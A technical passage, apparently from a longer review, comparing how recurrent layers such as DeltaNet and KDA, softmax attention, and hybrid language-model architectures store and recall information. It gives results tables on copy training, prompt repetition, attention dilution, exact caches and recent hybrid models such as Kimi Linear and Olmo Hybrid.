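The strongest evidence of unused capacity comes from retraining. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained DeltaNet the same passage twice in a row and measured how many tokens of the second copy it predicted correctly. The model always received the correct preceding tokens, so it could predict some of the second copy without remembering the first.

| Passage length | DeltaNet before copy training | DeltaNet after | Softmax attention before |
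|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 56% | – | 95.4% |
| 4,096 tokens | about 50% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 16,384 tokens | – | 62% | – |

Before copy training, DeltaNet did about as well at 4,096 tokens as it did without seeing the passage first. Copy training raised its accuracy at that length to 99.8% with the same state size. Further training on longer passages raised its accuracy at 16,384 tokens to 98%.

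The low starting figure at 4,096 tokens may reflect the length of the test as well as a failure to learn copying, because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as the training texts. Softmax attention also failed at that length. At 2,048 tokens, the passage and its copy fit within the training length, so DeltaNet's 56% against 95.4% is better evidence that ordinary training hadn't taught it to copy.

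The success of copy training shows that the same architecture and state size can store the passage. It doesn't show that the pretrained state already contained it, because copy training changes the weights. The training also lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on ordinary text, from 49.4% to 22.4% when the source passage was absent.

Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore tried two milder changes during the last 20% of language-model training. *Sentence repetition* copies passages averaging 64 tokens to later places in the same text, until they make up about 10% of it. This raises the share of tokens that complete a rare pair from 1.7% to 2.86%. The other method gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts better with a long context than with a short one:

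```
Δ = log p(token | full context) − log p(token | short context)

weight = min(e^Δ, 5)   if Δ > 1
weight = 1             otherwise
```

The short context has at most 512 tokens, and a token with fewer than 128 tokens of short context always keeps a weight of 1. Otherwise, a token that is three times as likely with the full context as with the short one counts three times as much. But this weighting can only strengthen an ability the model already has. If the model hasn't learned to use a distant cue, Δ is near zero and the token gets no extra weight.

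The table shows accuracy at extracting facts from documents and answering questions about them. Perplexity is the average over two language-modelling tests.

| Model and training | Extraction | Questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighting | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
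| KDA, both throughout training | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax attention, both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Using both methods throughout training more than doubled KDA's extraction accuracy but raised perplexity by about 1.8 points. More repetition brought little further benefit. At a rate of 58%, recall was worse and perplexity was higher than at 22%.

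The gains also didn't carry over to every task. In one test that hides a number in ordinary text, repetition lowered accuracy from 48% to 21% for Gated DeltaNet and from 30% to 7% for GLA. The models often predicted each token of an answer correctly when given the ones before it, but failed to produce the whole answer on their own.

### Telling the failures apart

Text length and the position of the lost facts help distinguish some of these explanations. Too little forgetting can explain why Mamba-2 breaks down on texts longer than those in training, but not why Mamba loses numbers within 256 tokens or why DeltaNet copies poorly within its training length. Recency bias makes a model lose old facts but keep recent ones, while an overloaded or unfamiliar state makes it lose recent ones too, as in the passkey test. A single model can have both problems at different lengths.

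A model may forget the wrong things simply because it had too little incentive to remember them, so these two explanations are harder to separate. A number in a news report takes a lot of capacity to store and seldom appears again, so dropping it may be a good choice for next-token prediction. The loss matters only if a reader later asks about the number. A direct test would be to train Hossain and colleagues' first model to preserve its input, instead of keeping its weights fixed, and check whether it then retains the numbers. DeltaNet's nearly perfect copies of ordinary web text suggest that it would, although DeltaNet has a different update rule and a larger state.

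The retraining results are the strongest support for the incentive explanation, because retraining changed what the models remembered without changing their architecture or state size. After training with both methods, all four recurrent models predicted distant rare pairs better than softmax attention with standard training. But the same methods also improved softmax attention. Compared with an equally trained softmax model, KDA's extra loss on these pairs fell from 0.33 to 0.22 nats and GLA's from 0.56 to 0.34. Across the four models, a stronger incentive in the last fifth of training left between 60% and 71% of the original gap. Recall training throughout might reduce the gap further, as it did for KDA's extraction accuracy.

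## Selecting when reading instead of when writing: softmax attention and mixed designs

A recurrent memory selects what to keep as each token arrives, before later queries are available, and it can't recover what it erases. Softmax attention keeps an entry for every token and selects among them once it has the query. Reading leaves the entries unchanged, so it can select different ones for the next query. Better training can improve a recurrent layer's selections, but the layer still makes them without access to later text.

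### A question before or after the document

Suppose a document lists 1,000 names, each with a 12-bit number (0 to 4,095), and a user wants the number for one name.

| | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| What a recurrent model must hold | One name, then one number (about 22 bits) | All 1,000 numbers (12,000 bits) |
| State entries this takes in practice | A few dozen | About 32,000 |
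| What attention stores | All 1,000 pairs | All 1,000 pairs |

The second row uses the ratio that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, about one retrieved pair for every 32 state entries. Two 128 × 128 heads have enough room for this document. A list of 100,000 names would need 3.2 million state entries, about 24 times as many as one layer of their language models has.

When the question comes first, a recurrent model can filter the list, as Mamba did when Jelassi and colleagues put the query before the string. But if the user then asks about a second name, the model has to read the list again, whereas attention only has to compare the new query with the same cache.

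### Reading the document twice

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) connects this order effect to *set disjointness*, a classic problem in the theory of communication. A program reads list A, then list B, and must decide whether they share an item. Any item in A might appear in B, so the program has to store all of A. Recall has the same structure, with the document's keys as A and the questions as B.

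They tested this on Based, a linear-attention model with a large state, using pairs of lists of up to 1,024 items that had one item in common. The models found the shared item more often when the shorter list came first, and the difference tended to be larger for small states.

If the input appears twice, as A B A B, the shorter list always comes before a copy of the longer one. Arora and colleagues proved that a variant of Based can then solve the problem with memory proportional to the shorter list. Gated convolutions such as Hyena and H3 still need memory proportional to the longer list.

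The practical version repeats the whole prompt, in the order document, question, document, question. Across 16 pretrained recurrent models and six tests, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points. The table shows the average for three models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

| Model | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% | 10.0 |
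| Based | 40.3% | 51.8% | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% | 11.8 |

The Transformer gained almost as much as the recurrent models, even though its cache already held the whole document after the first pass. So most of the gain may have little to do with limited memory. On the second pass, every layer computes the document's keys and values with the question already in the context, which could help any model. Limited memory may matter more on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, where Mamba gained 13.8 points and the Transformer 5.5. But the Transformer started at 83.7% there and had less room to improve.

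Repetition doubles the length of the prompt, but a recurrent model can still process it quickly. Based processed a doubled prompt of 32,768 tokens 11.9 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 processed the unrepeated prompt. Repetition also requires keeping an exact copy of the text outside the model.

Arora and colleagues also built the second look into an architecture, JRT-RNN, which sums the keys and values of the first 1,024 tokens before it computes any outputs. Even the first token's output can then reflect a question at the end of the prompt, and the next layer can use that information when it writes to its state. At 1.3 billion parameters, JRT-RNN averaged 49.5%, compared with 42.6% for Based and 51.4% for a Transformer. But JRT-RNN received the shortest documents twice, to fill its 1,024 positions, and with ordinary padding its average would be 47.5%. On FDA documents of 2,000 tokens,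 it scored 55.2% and the Transformer 79.7%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto later repeated sentences in the training data instead, so the user doesn't have to repeat anything in the prompt.

### When too many entries compete

Exact storage doesn't guarantee that attention finds the right entry. Suppose the right key's score exceeds the scores of n other entries by the same amount Δ. Its softmax weight is then

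```
weight = 1 / (1 + n e^(−Δ))
```

| Competing entries | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 18% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 77% |

The right entry has more than half the weight as long as the number of competitors, n, is below e^Δ, where Δ is the right entry's lead. Ten times as many competitors therefore require a lead larger by 2.3. A model can produce larger leads with longer queries and keys, but training only rewards leads as large as the training texts require.

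*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) describes a case in which softmax attention can barely select. The delta rule needs keys of length 1, and if attention uses the same short vectors, its scores range only from about −0.83 to 0.83. A perfect match among 63 perpendicular keys then gets about 3.5% of the weight. Longer vectors widen the range to about ±11 and raise that share to 99.9%. Near-matches are harder to suppress. A key whose cosine with the query is 0.8 scores only 2.2 below a perfect match, so nine such keys together get as much weight as the right one.

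Scores on long texts do fall in practice. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RULER score of Olmo 3 7B drops from 95.8 at 4,000 tokens to 70.9 at 64,000. Olmo 3 7B is an open Transformer in which a quarter of the layers keep every token and the rest keep only the last 4,096. Dilution may contribute to the drop, but so may the position encoding, which the developers had to stretch for long texts.

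### Forget gates and eviction in attention

The Forgetting Transformer limits dilution by adding a forget gate to softmax attention. Each token produces a factor f between 0 and 1, and the weight of an earlier token i becomes proportional to

```
(f_{i+1} · … · f_t) exp(q_t·k_i / √d)
```

Mamba-2 multiplies old content by the same kind of product. Here the entries stay in the cache, and only their weights shrink.

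With a constant f of 0.999 and a lead of 10, all the competitors together carry at most as much weight as 1,000 recent ones, however long the text is. A fact from 100 tokens ago gets 95% of the weight, compared with 2% among a million competitors without a gate. But a fact from 10,000 tokens ago gets only 0.1%. An input-dependent gate can preserve such a fact, as in a recurrent layer, but the model computes the gate's value before later queries exist, so selection again happens at writing time. This selection is less final than erasing, because a query can still retrieve a faded entry whose key matches much better than the others.

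*Eviction* removes entries from the cache to save memory. A sliding window always removes the oldest entries, while other methods remove those that have received little attention so far. Some methods use the current question to choose which entries to remove. *PAIR* (2026) points out that when several questions follow one document, an entry removed for the first question can't return for the second unless the model reads the document again. In the list of names, a cache reduced to the first answer would be no more useful for the second question than a recurrent state that kept only that answer.

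### A few attention layers among recurrent ones

*Hybrid* models stack recurrent layers and attention layers. Developers choose which layers use attention. Those layers store every token exactly, and each query selects among the stored tokens.

In Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers of Olmo 3 7B with Gated DeltaNet, which gives three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The memory for four consecutive layers at 32,000 tokens follows from their figures, here for attention with 8 key-value heads:

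| Four layers | Memory |
|---|---|
| Four with full attention | 512 MiB |
| One with full attention, three with 4,096-token windows | 176 MiB |
| One with full attention, three with Gated DeltaNet | 131 MiB |

The single full-attention layer uses almost all the remaining memory. The hybrid saves about three quarters of the memory compared with full attention, but only a quarter compared with the windows. Its cache still grows with the text, which by Zhou's theorem is necessary in any model whose recall is to grow with the text's length.

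The RULER scores compare learned forgetting in three quarters of the layers with a fixed rule that drops everything older than 4,096 tokens:

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, stretched positions | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, stretched positions | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, no position encoding | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

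At 4,000 tokens, the windows cover the whole text, so every layer of Olmo 3 has exact storage, and Olmo 3 leads by three points. On longer texts, the hybrid leads. At 64,000 tokens, its lead is 6.0 points when both models handle position encoding the same way. Merrill and colleagues highlight a gain of 14.1 points at that length, but more than half of it comes from removing the position encoding.

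They also found benefits unrelated to memory. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens. They attribute this to differences in what the two kinds of layer can do. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), attention likewise retrieves the information needed for a query, while the recurrent layers track a changing state. A program that swaps variables many times and then prints one of them requires both. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can solve some problems of this kind that neither type of layer can solve alone. Their recurrent layers use the extended range of β, which allows sign flips.

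In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a hybrid more directly with a model that uses attention in every layer. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any token, and combines KDA with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token. When both models were trained with the same recipe, the hybrid beat the MLA-only version on all the tasks they evaluated. It needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. According to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the developers chose three KDA layers per attention layer because this ratio best balanced accuracy and efficiency.

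The recurrent layers of a hybrid may specialise in nearby text. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes KDA forget gates that start training at fairly small values, so the state at first holds mostly recent tokens. If the attention layers already handle distant recall, raising those values does less to reduce the training loss.

### A small exact cache beside the state

Cui's design, HOLA, adds a cache of 64 exact key-value pairs to every layer of a Gated DeltaNet model. The layer ranks tokens by how strongly they changed the state:

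```
score_t = β_t |v_t − old|
```

Here *old* is the same quantity as in the delta rule, so a repeated line of boilerplate scores close to zero. A new fact scores high if β is also high. The cache holds the 64 highest-scoring tokens so far, no matter how long ago they appeared, so the update rule determines which tokens the layer stores exactly.

Cui trained models with 340 million parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens. One control had the same cache but kept the 64 most recent tokens.

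| Model | WikiText perplexity | FDA | One hidden item in 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.32 | 11.7% | 14% |
| With the 64 most recent tokens | 25.04 | 16.9% | 24% |
| With the 64 largest writes | 22.92 | 20.1% | 58% |
| Transformer | 26.88 | 46.1% | 0% |

The cache adds little to peak memory, which was 0.75 GB with it and 0.72 GB without it at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The Transformer found the hidden item every time at 2,000 tokens, so its score of zero reflects being tested on a text 16 times as long as those in training.

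About half of the improvement in perplexity comes from having any exact cache, since caching only the 64 most recent tokens achieves that much. Reading the cache sharply also matters. In a smaller model, adding the cache with short queries and keys barely changed perplexity (70.2 to 70.1), but longer vectors lowered it to 59.5.

The choice of which tokens to cache matters most for recalling distant facts. On a test of recalling a number from early in a 4,000-token input, the small model scored 55% without a cache and 67% when it cached the tokens with the largest writes. Caching tokens ranked by prediction error alone reduced the score to 22%, and ranking them by attention received reduced it to 43%.

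A large write can still be useless later. In the list of 1,000 names, every pair is new, so the scores are little help in predicting which one the user will want, and the cache can hold at most 6.4% of them. Zhoubian and colleagues list this as a general risk of memories that select what to store by surprise, since some content becomes relevant only later. HOLA's results with several hidden items were accordingly mixed. At 2,000 tokens, it raised accuracy from 17% to 28% when one key had several values, but lowered it from 24% to 18% when the model had to answer several queries.

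### States that grow slowly

Log-linear attention keeps several recurrent states, whose number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) motivates such structures by noting that compressing the whole past into one state can make precise recall difficult.

Each token starts with its own state. When two neighbouring states cover the same number of tokens, the layer merges them, much as binary addition carries a digit. After 1,000 tokens, six states remain, covering 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 tokens from oldest to newest. The current token sets a weight for each state, so the layer can select a stretch of text when it reads.

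A fixed schedule determines what gets merged, and only a token that still has a state to itself is stored exactly. With random keys of width 128 and full-strength writes, the interference formula gives the possible gain if the layer reads only the right state:

| Where the fact is | Other items in its state | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One state for all 1,000 tokens | 999 | 7.8 |
| Oldest of the six states | 511 | 4.0 |
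| Newest of the six states | 7 | 0.05 |

The gain is much larger for recent facts than for old ones. It also varies with the exact sequence length, because at 1,024 tokens the merges leave a single state. A million tokens need at most 20 states, which for a 128 × 128 head use as much memory as the keys and values of 1,280 tokens. A full cache would hold the keys and values of all million tokens.

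### Hybrids in large models

Several large models released in 2025 and 2026 use hybrids, usually with about three recurrent layers per attention layer:

| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Ratio to attention | Developers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | KDA | 3 : 1 | Better results, smaller cache, faster generation |
| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 : 1 | Solves more kinds of problem, needs less training data |
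| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | KDA | 69 : 24 | Efficient scaling, lower price on long texts |

Qwen3.6-27B and AliceAI's 80-billion-parameter model also use a three-to-one ratio. Merrill and colleagues list Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 as hybrids. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.8, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* adds GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses KDA.

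Kimi K3 is by far the largest model in the table, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of about a million tokens. Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) calls KDA an efficient foundation for scaling attention and says it helps keep prices low despite the long context.

*NVFP4-MLA* (2026) puts K3's cache at 27,648 bytes per token, or 27 GiB for a text of maximum length. If all 93 layers used the same attention, the cache would take about 105 GiB. If each KDA head has a 128 × 128 state at two bytes per entry, the recurrent states take about 0.2 GiB in total. Storing the cache at roughly four bits per number shrinks it from 27 GiB to about 9 GiB, nearly as large a percentage reduction as replacing most of the attention layers gives.

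Mixing tokens at writing time also makes it harder to reuse work between requests. When two requests begin with the same text, a server can reuse the attention cache for the shared part by dropping the later entries. It can't cut a recurrent state this way because the later tokens are already mixed in, so it needs copies of the state saved at suitable points. Kimi developed a separate method for reusing KDA states and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

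The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 KDA layers but changes the other 24 to sparse attention. According to Raschka, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, about 0.2% of a full-length text. This reduces computation and also limits dilution, because a score lead of 7.6 is enough to give the right entry half the weight among 2,047 competitors. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar indexer to choose blocks of text. If the indexer misses the right token, that query fails, but the token stays in the cache, where later queries can still select it.
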